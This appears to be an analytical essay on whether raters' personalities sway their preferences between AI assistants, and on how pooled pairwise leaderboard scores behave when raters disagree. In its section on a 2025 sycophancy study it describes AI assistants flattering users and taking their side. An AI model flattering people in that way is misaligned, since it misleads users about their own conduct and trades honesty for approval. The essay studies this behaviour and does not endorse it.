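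However, no student compared the two models. The Rationals who rated GPT-4 and the Rationals who rated Claude were different people, four in each group. Because the table compares Idealists with other Idealists, any generosity shared by the type cancels out, but differences in generosity between individual students do not. If students' rating levels had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the averages of two groups of four would typically differ by about 0.35 points even with equally helpful models, which is almost half the gap the researchers found.

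Students also had different conversations. In the loan task, those who wrote short prompts were more likely to get the right answer than those who pasted in large parts of the table. Each group had four students, so one who prompted badly could noticeably lower a model's average.

The near-tie also makes gaps in opposite directions less surprising. When the pooled averages are equal and the types are the same size, the four gaps must add up to about zero. If chance gives GPT-4 a large lead with one type, Claude's combined lead across the other three must be about as large.

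The uncertainty in d can be estimated with a standard formula, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups:

standard error of d ≈ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + d²/(2(n₁ + n₂)))

With four people in each group, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 2.8 for Rationals and from −0.1 to 3.0 for Idealists. Both intervals include zero and extend to about 3, so the data are compatible with anything from no preference to a very large one.

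Even these intervals are valid only if d describes differences between people, and it appears not to. Treating each model's four task averages as the observations gives d values of exactly 1.31 and 1.44. In that calculation, the standard deviation measures how much a group's average changed from task to task, not how much the students differed. This matters most for the Idealists who used Claude, because their task averages (4.25, 4.5, 4.25 and 4.5) varied little, which makes d large.

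If d is calculated from the spread of the students' ratings within each task, which the appendix also gives, it falls to about 0.6 for Rationals and 0.85 for Idealists. With four people per group, the intervals become −0.8 to 2.0 and −0.6 to 2.3. These figures are rough, and d would probably be higher if calculated from each student's average over the four tasks, which varies less than a single rating. The appendix also contains at least one error. It gives a standard deviation of 2.30 for four ratings with an average of 2.75, but four whole numbers from 1 to 5 with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 2.06.

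The researchers also used a language model to score the tone of the students' written comments. Rationals were more positive about GPT-4, and Idealists and Guardians about Claude. These scores add little independent evidence because the same students were describing the same sessions.

It is also unclear what the result would mean for agreeableness or openness, because Keirsey types are not Big Five traits. For example, an Idealist's imagination and a Rational's interest in ideas both sound like openness. The models are also old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, so any difference in character between them may not exist between their successors.

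### Flattery, biology homework and a hospital robot

Larger studies have since measured the Big Five directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel and then an AI's verdict on it. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight rounds. Half of the participants got an AI that took the user's side, and the rest got one that told the user they were in the wrong.

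People rated the quality of the flattering answers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. As in the student experiment, each person saw only one version. But with about 400 people per version, differences in how generously people rate should nearly average out.

More agreeable people gave higher quality ratings overall in both experiments, by 0.15 and 0.17 points for each point of agreeableness, after adjusting for their attitudes to AI and other traits. This fits the small effect on rating level found elsewhere. Openness had no significant effect on the ratings. To see whether the traits also affected preference between the two versions, Cheng and colleagues tested whether each trait changed the effect of flattery on six outcomes, including quality, trust and the wish to use the AI again.

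Two results for agreeableness were significant at the 5% level. In the live conversations, flattery increased people's wish to return by an average of 0.61 points, and each extra point of agreeableness reduced this effect by 0.33 points. In the experiment with written quarrels, agreeableness reduced the effect of flattery on trust in the AI's performance. Neither result appeared in the other experiment, and neither remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Agreeableness had no significant interaction for ratings of quality in either experiment, and openness had none for any of the six outcomes.

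The corrected values imply 258 tests in total, with 22 for each outcome in one experiment and 21 in the other, counting age, gender and other characteristics as well as personality. About 13 of the tests should have p-values below 5% by chance, and 12 did.

These results make it unlikely that agreeableness has a large effect on the preference for flattery, but the experiments could have missed a moderate one. Judging by the margins of error for the traits that Cheng and colleagues list, an interaction between a trait and flattery had to reach about 0.2 to 0.3 points per trait point to be statistically significant for quality, which is around half the effect of flattery. The experiments are also a poor test of openness, because curious or imaginative people have no obvious reason to like flattery more or less than others do.

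Openness might matter more for the feedback that Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) tested in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*. They gave 321 Japanese high school students seven biology questions, with feedback from GPT-5 in six designs. One design was plain, and the others added highlighted keywords, concrete steps, fuller coverage, praise, or ideas from university-level biology. The system chose a design at random for each question, so the same student could rate several designs.

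Most students liked the Novelty design, which included university-level ideas, less than plain feedback, although students high in openness might be expected to enjoy it. For example, the odds that students agreed it was easy to understand were about half as high as for plain feedback.

The researchers sorted the students into three profiles by their Big Five scores. Students in the Social profile, which was low in openness, gave Novelty relatively high marks for teaching them something new. This tendency was weaker in the Adaptable profile, which was high in openness. That is the opposite of the simple prediction, but Adaptable students were also high in conscientiousness and agreeableness, so openness may not be the reason. They may also have known more biology already, which the analysis did not account for.

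Students in the three profiles gave significantly different scores on all six criteria, which included trustworthiness and clarity. But the tests pooled scores across all the designs, so students in some profiles could simply have given higher scores overall. Furuhashi and colleagues say their results are not evidence that particular profiles prefer particular designs. Students in all three profiles tended to like the highlighted keywords and to rate the praise relatively low.

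In *Understanding Engagement and Intrusiveness in Assistive Human-Robot Interaction Using Individual Traits*, Bo, Hriscu and colleagues (2026) had 32 volunteers compare two robot assistants. The volunteers collected items for a patient in a mock hospital storeroom, once with each robot. One robot followed them around and kept offering help. The other came closer mainly when the volunteer or the task seemed to need it. Fourteen volunteers preferred the first robot, 15 preferred the second and 3 had no preference.

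More open people tended to prefer the robot that followed them. For each extra point of openness, the odds of choosing the other, more reserved robot fell by almost two thirds. Because the overall vote was nearly even, an effect this large, if real, would mean that more and less open people tend to prefer different robots. But the result was not significant (p = 0.072), and the 95% interval runs from an 88% fall in the odds to a 9% rise. Agreeableness had no meaningful effect. With 29 usable choices, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.5 or higher, which would be very large for a personality trait.

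The evidence on openness is thin. It consists mainly of style choices by ten people, a suggestive result from 29 robot users, and larger studies that either tested something unrelated to openness or mixed it with other traits. Agreeableness has had at least one large test, which found no reliable effect on preference.

The wider literature does not settle the question. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, searched for peer-reviewed studies of how users' personality affects their view of tools based on language models, and found twelve. All twelve reported some association, most often with how useful people found a tool, but the traits involved varied. How useful someone finds a tool also differs from which of two answers they prefer.

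Every study in the review by Wittig and colleagues found some link to personality, perhaps partly because the review included only studies in which personality was a main subject. Its search would miss null results reported in an appendix, such as those of Cheng and colleagues. Wittig and colleagues' own survey of software developers shows how unstable results from small samples can be. Among 29 developers, the more agreeable ones had worse experiences with AI assistants at work, but in a follow-up with 11 developers about a year later, the more agreeable ones had better experiences.

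### How many raters a convincing test would need

To show that a trait changes preferences, a study needs each rater to compare both assistants several times. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came close in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, 500 people talked to three unnamed AIs in random order. One AI agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed, which leaves plenty of disagreement that personality might explain. However, each person chose only once, and a single choice may depend on how one short conversation went.

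A better test would show every rater the answers of assistants A and B to the same 20 requests, with the names hidden and the positions random. If raters wrote their own requests, more open raters might ask about different topics, and those topics could cause an apparent difference in taste. The researchers would measure each rater's preference as the share of the 20 votes that went to A, then correlate that share with agreeableness or openness. Ideally, they would state beforehand which assistant they expect each kind of rater to prefer.

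The number of raters depends on how small an effect the study should be able to detect. For a correlation r, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level requires about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84)/artanh(r))² + 3

people. The function artanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is almost equal to r when r is small. For a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 194 people, and for 0.1 it gives 783. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people.

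These figures apply to the observed correlation, which measurement error weakens. Suppose the true correlation between agreeableness and preference is 0.2. Take the reliabilities of 0.76 for nine agreeableness items and 0.41 for two, as before. Votes are unreliable too. If two votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, which is only an assumption, a single vote has a reliability of 0.1 and the share of 20 votes has one of 0.69. The expected correlation is then 0.2 multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities:

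| Items for agreeableness | Votes per rater | Expected correlation | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measurement error | No measurement error | 0.20 | 194 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.14 | about 370 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.11 | about 690 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.06 | about 2,580 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.04 | about 4,780 |

With a nine-item questionnaire, asking each rater for 20 votes instead of one cuts the number of raters needed by about 85%. A longer questionnaire also helps, but less. Ten raters would never be enough, however many votes each cast, because the study would still have only ten trait scores.

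Showing that a trait reverses which answer raters prefer takes more data than showing that it changes how strongly they prefer one. A significant correlation shows that answer A's lead changes with the trait, but raters at every trait level might still prefer A. For a reversal, one group of raters must clearly prefer A and another must clearly prefer answer B. If A's true win rate is 55% in the first group and 45% in the second, each group needs nearly 800 independent votes for an 80% chance of a significant result. Votes by the same rater are not independent, so more are needed if raters vote more than once.

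## Do raters favour assistants that resemble them?

People tend to like others who share their attitudes and traits, a pattern psychologists call similarity-attraction. The similarity effect is the same pattern in how raters judge AI assistants. For example, a reserved rater thinks better of a reserved assistant than of a chatty one.

### Similarity or a general taste

A preference that nearly all raters share can be mistaken for a similarity effect. In *Understanding the Effects of Conversational Agent Personality*, Byeon, Oh and Hsieh (2026) had 190 people read a chatbot's answers about Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film. GPT-4 had rewritten the answers to sound high or low in one of the Big Five traits, and the readers rated their credibility from 1 to 7. Conscientious answers averaged 5.57 and careless ones 3.85, while agreeable answers averaged 4.83 and disagreeable ones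 3.81. Readers found extraverted and neurotic answers less credible than their opposites, and openness made no reliable difference.

Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable and conscientious, so a finding that people prefer an assistant like themselves may only reflect a preference for pleasant, careful assistants.

A little algebra separates the two explanations. Let u be a rater's extraversion and a the assistant's, both in standard deviations from the average rater. Suppose that an assistant loses c × (u − a)² points for being unlike the rater. If a lively assistant is at a = 1 and a reserved one at a = −1, then:

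lead of the lively assistant = d + 4c × u

Here d is the general taste for liveliness, which raises every rater's preference for the lively assistant by the same amount. The similarity effect makes that preference stronger the more extraverted the rater is. If d is large enough, almost everyone prefers the lively assistant despite the similarity effect.

The formula also predicts that, leaving aside differences in rating level, extraverts will score the lively assistant higher than introverts do and the reserved assistant lower. If only one of these predictions holds, extraversion still changes the lead, but resemblance is a less convincing explanation.

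### Talking to a mirror image

Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues (2026), in *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, report the most direct evidence for a similarity effect. They recruited 100 people for each of three experiments. Every participant had two text chats, each with a version of GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 instructed to express a particular personality. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

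In the first experiment, one version of the assistant sounded anxious and the other calm. The 89 people in the analysis felt much closer to the calm version, which averaged 0.61 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.20 for the anxious version. But the more anxious people were, the closer they felt to the anxious version (a correlation of 0.30). Anxiety had no significant correlation with how close they felt to the calm one. The published correlation between anxiety and the gap between the two versions is 0.22, but the p-value and effect size beside it fit a correlation of about 0.27.

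The second experiment compared an extraverted version with an introverted one, and 97 people remained in the analysis. More extraverted people felt closer to the extraverted version (correlation 0.28). The correlation for the introverted version was 0.02, so introverts felt no closer to it than extraverts did. Castiello and colleagues suggest that calm and introversion are hard to convey in a short chat.

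The preregistered third experiment tested all five Big Five traits at once. All 100 participants filled in the 44-item Big Five questionnaire, then chatted with one model that mirrored their five scores and one that inverted them, so that a 4 became a 2. People felt closer to the model that mirrored them, by 0.57 standard deviations of the difference between their two closeness scores (95% interval 0.36 to 0.78).

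Of the participants, 64% felt closer to the mirror. If the differences followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.57 would mean that about 72% did. The two figures are just about compatible, since a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Some people may also have scored both chats equally, and a few very strong preferences for the mirror could have raised the average.

Castiello and colleagues do not say how many of the other 36% preferred the inverse and how many had no preference. No trait predicted a preference for the inverse. They suggest that these people may have been reacting to how artificial the conversation was, but haven't tested this. A simpler possibility is that some participants had scores near the midpoint, where the mirror and the inverse are almost the same. In line with this, the mirror's lead was larger for people whose two chatbots differed more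 (p = 0.045).

### Was the mirror just nicer?

The mirror may have done better because it was more pleasant. It wrote more positive messages and fewer negative ones than the inverse, and both differences were larger than the difference in how close people felt. The supplement to an earlier version of the paper, *Affiliation in human-AI interactions based on shared psychological traits*, contains instructions to use "skeptical, critical, or blunt" language when the agreeableness score was low and careless language when conscientiousness was low. The inverse was therefore rather unpleasant for a typical participant.

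The two explanations predict different results for disagreeable people, whose mirror is blunt and whose inverse is warm. If everyone likes warmth, the mirror's lead over the inverse should rise steadily with the participant's agreeableness and be negative for the least agreeable participants. If people like assistants that resemble them, the lead should be large at both ends of the agreeableness scale and small in the middle.

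Castiello and colleagues tested whether the mirror's lead rose steadily with trait scores. It did for agreeableness, and also for extraversion once they dropped openness and conscientiousness from the analysis because these added little. This fits a general taste for warm and lively chatbots, but a preference for similar chatbots would produce much the same pattern if few participants scored below the midpoint. A general taste for calm chatbots should reduce the mirror's lead among neurotic people, but the lead tended to be larger among them, though not significantly.

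A small change to the design, having each participant talk to both their own mirror and another participant's, would settle the question. If every personality served once as a participant's own mirror and once as someone else's, pleasant personalities would be equally common in both conditions, and general taste would cancel out.

Even a real similarity effect in this experiment would not show that people judge a similar assistant's answers to be better, because the outcome was felt affiliation, measured as the average of six statements. Two of these, "I felt that we are similar" and a statement about feeling different, are directly about resemblance. A participant who merely noticed the mirrored personality would give that assistant a higher score without liking it any more. Other statements, such as those about enjoying the conversation and wanting to chat again, come closer to a preference.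 Castiello and colleagues list a greater willingness to chat again among the results in their discussion of the third experiment, but not greater enjoyment.

The chats were also very different from ordinary use of an assistant. The models posed as friends, replied in two or three sentences and had no task to complete. In the second experiment, the extraverted version used words like "adventure" and "climbing", while the introverted version used words like "quiet" and "reading". Participants could have felt close to a chatbot because it seemed to share their hobbies, which rarely come up in tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

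The researchers also have ties to OneReach.ai, whose platform ran the conversations. The company funded fellowships for two of the four, and a third is its scientific adviser. They declare no competing interests and say that the funders had no role in the study. They preregistered the main test of the third experiment before collecting the data, which gives some protection against bias.

### Planning a trip with three assistants

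*Vibe Check* tested resemblance in a more practical setting. Its 150 participants filled in a 20-item Big Five questionnaire, then spent up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with an assistant built on GPT-4o. The assistant expressed all five traits at a low level for 50 people, a medium level for another 50 and a high level for the other 50. Emotional stability replaced neuroticism, so the high-level assistant was calm as well as curious, organised, lively and warm.

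The medium assistant did best. Trust in it averaged 5.79 out of 7, against 5.52 for the high assistant and 5.30 for the low one. It beat the low assistant on all six measures, including enjoyment and intention to adopt, but reliably beat the high assistant on only two, likeability and perceived intelligence. One participant found the high assistant exhausting and compared it to "a teenage cheerleader".

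The researchers then measured how close each participant's five scores were to the assistant's, on a scale from 0 (as far apart as possible) to 1 (identical). Closeness correlated with all six judgements, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.30. Taken alone, these results look like evidence that raters favour assistants that resemble them.

However, how close participants were to their assistant in personality depended heavily on which assistant they got. A participant with exactly average scores would have a closeness of 0.80 to the medium assistant, 0.62 to the high one and 0.34 to the low one. The actual median closeness in the three groups followed the same order, at about 0.72, 0.54 and 0.30. If people liked the medium assistant for any reason, such as its professional tone, closeness would correlate with their judgements even if resemblance itself had no effect.

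When the researchers controlled for which assistant each person had used, closeness explained only another 0.9% to 2.5% of the variance in the five judgements for which they give figures. The largest increase was for trust, where one test gave p = 0.049 and another p = 0.084. The researchers acknowledge that their sample was too small to measure such increases well. Controlling for the assistant may also remove part of a real effect, because the medium assistant could have done best because it resembled most people. With only three assistants and one rating session per person, the study can't show which explanation is right.

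The same problem affects the finding that a mismatch in openness mattered little. The table shows how far a participant with average scores was from each assistant, in points on the five-point trait scale. The last column gives the correlation between mismatch on that trait and perceived intelligence, across all participants:

| Trait | Distance from low | Distance from medium | Distance from high | Correlation with perceived intelligence |
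|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.08 | 1.08 | 0.92 | −0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 3.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | −0.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.73 | 0.73 | 1.27 | −0.23 |
| Emotional stability | 2.48 | 0.48 | 1.52 | −0.22 |
| Extraversion | 1.63 | 0.37 | 2.37 | −0.23 |

People thought the medium assistant was the most intelligent and rated the other two about the same as each other. The medium assistant was clearly the closest to the average participant on conscientiousness, emotional stability and extraversion, so greater mismatch on these traits correlates with lower perceived intelligence. On openness and agreeableness, the high assistant was at least as close, and the correlations are weak. Openness may therefore seem unimportant because of where the average participant happened to score, so the weak correlation is poor evidence that open people don't care whether an assistant is curious and imaginative.

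The researchers also sorted participants into three groups by their pattern of mismatch, and the "Well-Aligned" group gave the most favourable judgements. But 77% of that group had used the medium assistant. Almost everyone in the other two groups had used the low or high assistant, so this analysis largely repeats the comparison between assistants.

### Disagreeable people don't want a rude assistant

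On agreeableness, only agreeable people seem to favour assistants that resemble them. In *Examining User Preference for Agreeableness in Chatbots*, Völkel and Kaya (2021) had 30 people get film recommendations from an agreeable, a neutral and a disagreeable chatbot. More agreeable people tended to be keener to use the agreeable chatbot again (a correlation of 0.47). With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.7.

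Disagreeable people showed no similar preference for the disagreeable chatbot, which swore and told people who liked comedies that they had bad taste. The typical participant gave it the lowest possible score for wanting to use it again. When nearly everyone scores a chatbot at the bottom of the scale, the scores vary too little to show much correlation with anything. The neutral chatbot was as popular as the agreeable one, and Völkel and Kaya conclude that chatbots need moderate personalities.

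A milder contrast between assistants gave a different one-sided result. In *Who wants to be nagged by AI?*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) showed 70 people aged 60 to 83 illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant gave and explained reminders and alerts. Half heard a highly agreeable assistant and half a less agreeable one. Participants rated the highly agreeable assistant as more likeable and trustworthy, but not more intelligent.

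More agreeable people gave the less agreeable assistant lower ratings for liking (a correlation of −0.50) and trust (−0.36). Their agreeableness made no significant difference to how they judged the agreeable assistant. These results are an exception to the weak general tendency, found in studies of rating level, for agreeable raters to be more generous.

In both studies, agreeable people favoured the warm assistant over the cold one more strongly than others did, but neither study found a group that preferred the cold one. An agreeable panel would probably give the warm assistant a bigger lead, and a less agreeable panel might give it a smaller one, but there is no evidence that a less agreeable panel would reverse the order. Disagreeable people may still want help when they ask for it, however critical they are themselves.

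### Sharing an opinion and sharing a personality

Earlier studies of matched personalities also found differing results. *Vibe Check* describes a test by Spagnolli and colleagues in which matching a text-based health assistant's Big Five profile to the user's brought no significant benefit. It also describes an experiment by Isbister and Nass in which people tended to prefer a character whose personality complemented their own.

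The largest study of the question found that shared opinions matter more than shared personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a controversial topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with GPT-5. They measured each participant's extraversion and opinion beforehand, then randomly assigned the model to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal.

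People found the model more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion, but not when it shared their personality. Introverts and extraverts rated the extraverted model about equally, but introverts rated the introverted model lower than extraverts did on competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction, which is the opposite of a similarity effect.

Eder and colleagues analysed similarity in opinion and in extraversion together. A one-standard-deviation closer match in opinion was associated with 0.19 standard deviations more perceived competence. For extraversion the figure was −0.06 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.005), so a closer match probably raises perceived competence very little, if at all, at least in a short debate.

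Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. Introverts may also have become used to lively assistants. The study tested only extraversion, so a match in agreeableness or openness could still matter.

The result is hard to reconcile with the second experiment by Castiello and colleagues, which tested the same trait and found that extraverts felt closer to an extraverted chatbot. The findings may differ because Castiello and colleagues asked people partly whether they felt similar to the chatbot, while Eder and colleagues asked mainly whether it was competent, trustworthy and satisfying. Eder and colleagues' questions are more relevant to evaluating assistants, and their sample was about ten times as large.

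Raters may also like an assistant's answer about a quarrel, a diet or a tax policy because they agree with it. If personality and opinions are correlated in the population, this could look like a preference for a similar personality. To measure the effect of personality similarity, researchers therefore need to hold the assistant's opinions constant or, as Eder and colleagues did, vary them separately from its personality.

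### What resemblance would do to a leaderboard

If raters favoured assistants that resemble them, an assistant's score would depend on how many raters resemble it. Pairwise votes cancel out a rater's general tendency to score high or low, but they would not cancel out this effect, because a rater can resemble one assistant more than the other.

In an extreme case, two assistants are equally good and every rater votes for the one closer to their own level of extraversion. Assistant A matches the average rater, and B is two standard deviations more extraverted. A is closer to every rater below the midpoint between them, which is one standard deviation above the average. If extraversion follows a bell curve, that is 84% of raters, so A wins 84% of the votes solely because its extraversion is average.

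A realistic effect would be much weaker. Suppose resemblance raises the chance of a vote for the closer assistant only from 50% to 55%. A's win rate is then 0.84 × 0.55 + 0.16 × 0.45, or about 53%, which is a lead of about 24 points on the chess rating scale that Arena uses. On the November leaderboard, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth. A different mix of raters would give the same two assistants different scores. The 55% is only an assumption, but the example shows that a small similarity effect could matter among close competitors.

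The example also assumes that the assistants have very different personalities, which may seldom be true of those at the top of a leaderboard. *Vibe Check* gave personality questionnaires to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and all four scored near the maximum for agreeableness and openness. If two assistants have the same personality, they resemble any given rater equally, so resemblance cannot favour either.

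These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later models may differ more from each other. The effect could also be larger when a company tests versions of one model with different personalities, such as a warm version against a blunt one. The version that wins could then depend on whether the testers themselves are warm or blunt.

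## What a pooled score means when raters disagree

If raters prefer different assistants, a pooled score depends on who the raters are. The same arithmetic determines how strongly it depends on them, whether they differ in personality, language or age. Invented groups with round numbers show the arithmetic most clearly.

### Two groups that cancel out

Suppose raters fall into two groups of equal size, and everyone votes equally often. The first group chooses assistant A over assistant B 80% of the time, and the second chooses B 80% of the time. A wins 80% of the first group's votes and 20% of the second's, which makes 50% overall.

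Indifferent raters would produce the same tie, whether they chose at random or declared a tie every time, since a tie counts as half a win for each side. They would be content with either assistant, but in the divided population any single choice gives half the raters the assistant they reject four times out of five.

Now let the group that prefers A make up 60% of the raters. A's win rate becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. To express a win rate p as a lead in Elo points, the chess-style units that Arena uses, take the odds of winning and apply a logarithm:

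lead in Elo points = 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p))

A win rate of 56% means odds of 1.27 to one, or a 42-point lead for A. A win rate of 80% means odds of four to one, or a 241-point lead. The leaderboard would show A 42 points ahead, although A is 241 points ahead in one group and 241 behind in the other.

A 42-point lead would not be unusual. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that Arena's top model had a 58% win rate against the model in twentieth place, a lead of 56 rating points. A gap of that size could mean that nearly everyone slightly prefers the leader, or that raters are split into two camps that strongly disagree and the camp favoring the leader is a little larger.

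If each rater votes only once, no analysis of the votes can distinguish the divided population from the indifferent one, because in both, each vote has a 50% chance of going to A. Two votes per rater on the same pair would be enough in principle. A rater from the divided population gives the same answer twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, compared with 50% for a rater from the indifferent population, who chooses at random. Detecting the disagreement therefore requires knowing which votes came from the same person, and the Bradley-Terry model does not use that information.

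Leaderboards collect few votes from each user. Aiyer and Shao (2026) report in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes in Arena's dataset from January 2024. That averages fewer than three votes per user, spread over many pairs of models and many kinds of request.

### The share at which the order flips

The two-group calculation works for any numbers. Let p₁ and p₂ be A's win rates in the two groups, and let w be the first group's share of the votes. The pooled win rate is a weighted average of the group win rates:

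P = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

A and B tie when P is one half. Solving for w gives the share at which the order flips:

w* = (½ − p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)

If the first group prefers A and the second prefers B, A leads whenever the first group's share of the votes is above w*. When A's win rates in the two groups are 80% and 20%, w* is 50%. When they are 80% and 40%, w* is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. In the second case, if the first group casts 30% of the votes, A wins 52% overall. A leads even though 70% of the votes come from a group that prefers B, because the smaller group's preference is more lopsided.

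The formula also shows how a weak personality effect could change the ranking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that raters high in openness choose A 55% of the time and all other raters choose it 48% of the time. A then leads only if open raters cast more than about 29% of the votes. A gets 50.8% of the votes from a panel with 40% open raters and 49.4% from a panel with 20%, so recruitment alone changes which assistant ranks first. But A is only about 6 Elo points ahead in the first panel and 4 points behind in the second, and a careful reader would treat both results as near-ties.

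The weight w is a group's share of the votes, which may differ from its share of people. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite tastes, if the group that prefers A votes three times as often, its share of the votes rises to 75%, A's win rate rises from 50% to 65%, and the tie becomes a 108-point lead. Similarly, if curious people enjoy testing chatbots and vote more often, their taste counts for more than their share of the raters.

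With more than two groups, the pooled win rate is still a weighted average, with one weight per group. Khalaf and colleagues write pooled results this way and point out that a leaderboard score implicitly fixes how much each kind of user and task counts. Anyone who publishes a pooled score therefore chooses how much each group's judgement counts, even if only by accepting whoever turns up. Counting every vote equally favours frequent voters, while counting every rater equally favours whichever groups the site attracts. A company could instead weight raters to match its customers, and a government could weight them to match its citizens. All of these choices are defensible, but they can produce different winners when raters disagree.

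*DashArena* (2026), a test of dashboards made by AI models, shows how much the choice of weights can matter in a real ranking, although it weighted tasks rather than raters. It ranked eight models using 3,325 judgements from an AI judge. The order stayed the same when every task had equal weight. When every topic had equal weight, two models swapped places, but their scores had already been too close to separate.

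If A wins more than half the votes in every group, reweighting the groups cannot remove its lead, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest group win rate.

### A majority favourite in second place

With three assistants, pooling can give a surprising result even when everyone agrees on the weights. Suppose that 55% of raters rank A first, B second and C third, and that the other 45% rank B first, C second and A third. The raters are invented, and they always vote according to their ranking. These are the win rates:

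| Assistant | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, yet B has by far the highest average win rate, because every rater prefers B to C. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley-Terry model also ranks B first. The fitted strengths are 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C, so B is 92 Elo points ahead of A. The model predicts that B will win 63% of the votes against A, but B wins 45%.

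The model matches the average win rates because it is fitted by maximum likelihood. The fit adjusts each strength until no small change would make the observed votes more probable. Suppose the model gives A a probability p of winning a particular vote. That vote adds 1 − p to the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to A's strength if A wins, and subtracts p if A loses. The slope is zero exactly when A's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and the same holds for every assistant. In the example, the model mispredicts the win rate in every match-up, but B's predicted rates of 63% against A and 82% against C still average 72.5%, as the actual ones do.

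The stronger assistant has the higher average. If B is stronger than A, the formula gives B a higher predicted win rate than A against any third assistant, and more than 50% against A itself. When every pair has the same number of votes, B's predicted average is therefore higher than A's. Since predicted and actual averages are equal, sorting assistants by strength gives the same order as sorting them by average win rate.

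Election theorists call this rule the Borda count. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. With 100 raters in the example, A gets 55 × 2 = 110 points, B gets 55 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 145, and C gets 45. Each assistant takes part in 200 comparisons, so dividing its points by 200 recovers the average win rates of 55%, 72.5% and 22.5%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result for the models that developers fit to people's choices when they train chatbots. With unlimited votes on randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit always orders the alternatives by their Borda count, whatever the hidden context is. Hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's data, such as a rater's identity or personality. The two orders can also match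 with limited data. *DashArena* replaced the Bradley-Terry model with plain average win rates and got exactly the same order of eight models.

The order of two assistants can therefore depend on a third. If C leaves the leaderboard, only the votes between A and B remain, and A leads by 35 Elo points instead of trailing by 92. This happens even though no rater has changed their mind about A or B, and none ranked C first. If a share q of raters rank A first and the rest rank it last, as before, then while C is present A's average win rate is q and B's is 1 − q/2, so A overtakes B only when q exceeds two thirds.

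The organiser's choice of match-ups can also decide which assistant wins. A Bradley-Terry fit follows average win rates only when all pairs get equal numbers of votes. Otherwise it adjusts for the strength of each opponent, but it also depends on how often each pair meets. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that when no set of strengths can reproduce the votes, the procedure finds the closest match, giving the most weight to the pairs that meet most often. In the three-assistant example, A overtakes B once A and B meet more than 4.5 times as often as either of them meets C.

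This worried Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) in *Distortion of AI Alignment* because Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy in Arena's published method, which divides the weight of each vote by the probability that the site would pick that pair. A vote on a pair shown ten times as often therefore gets a tenth of the weight. All pairs then count equally, and the Borda result applies again.

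### Votes and strength of feeling

A vote for an assistant counts the same whether the rater finds it slightly better or vastly better. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises high school students on college applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for students from low-income families. For the minority who are eligible, knowing about the grant may determine whether they can afford college.

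Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and each loses 1 unit of value by reading about the grant, while each of the others gains 20. (The values are invented.) Including the information benefits users by an average of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units, but 80% of them would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a system that instead follows the most intense preferences could end up serving a small group of extremists.

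If raters choose more consistently when they feel more strongly, their votes contain some information about intensity, but pooling distorts it. Suppose 30% of raters choose A 95% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 512 Elo points for A. The other 70% choose A 25% of the time, a lead of 191 points for B. Averaging these leads over all raters puts A ahead by about 20 points. But A's pooled win rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 46%, which puts B ahead by 28 points. The two results differ because a win rate cannot exceed 100%. If a rater already chooses A 95% of the time, that rate can rise by at most five percentage points, however much stronger the preference becomes.

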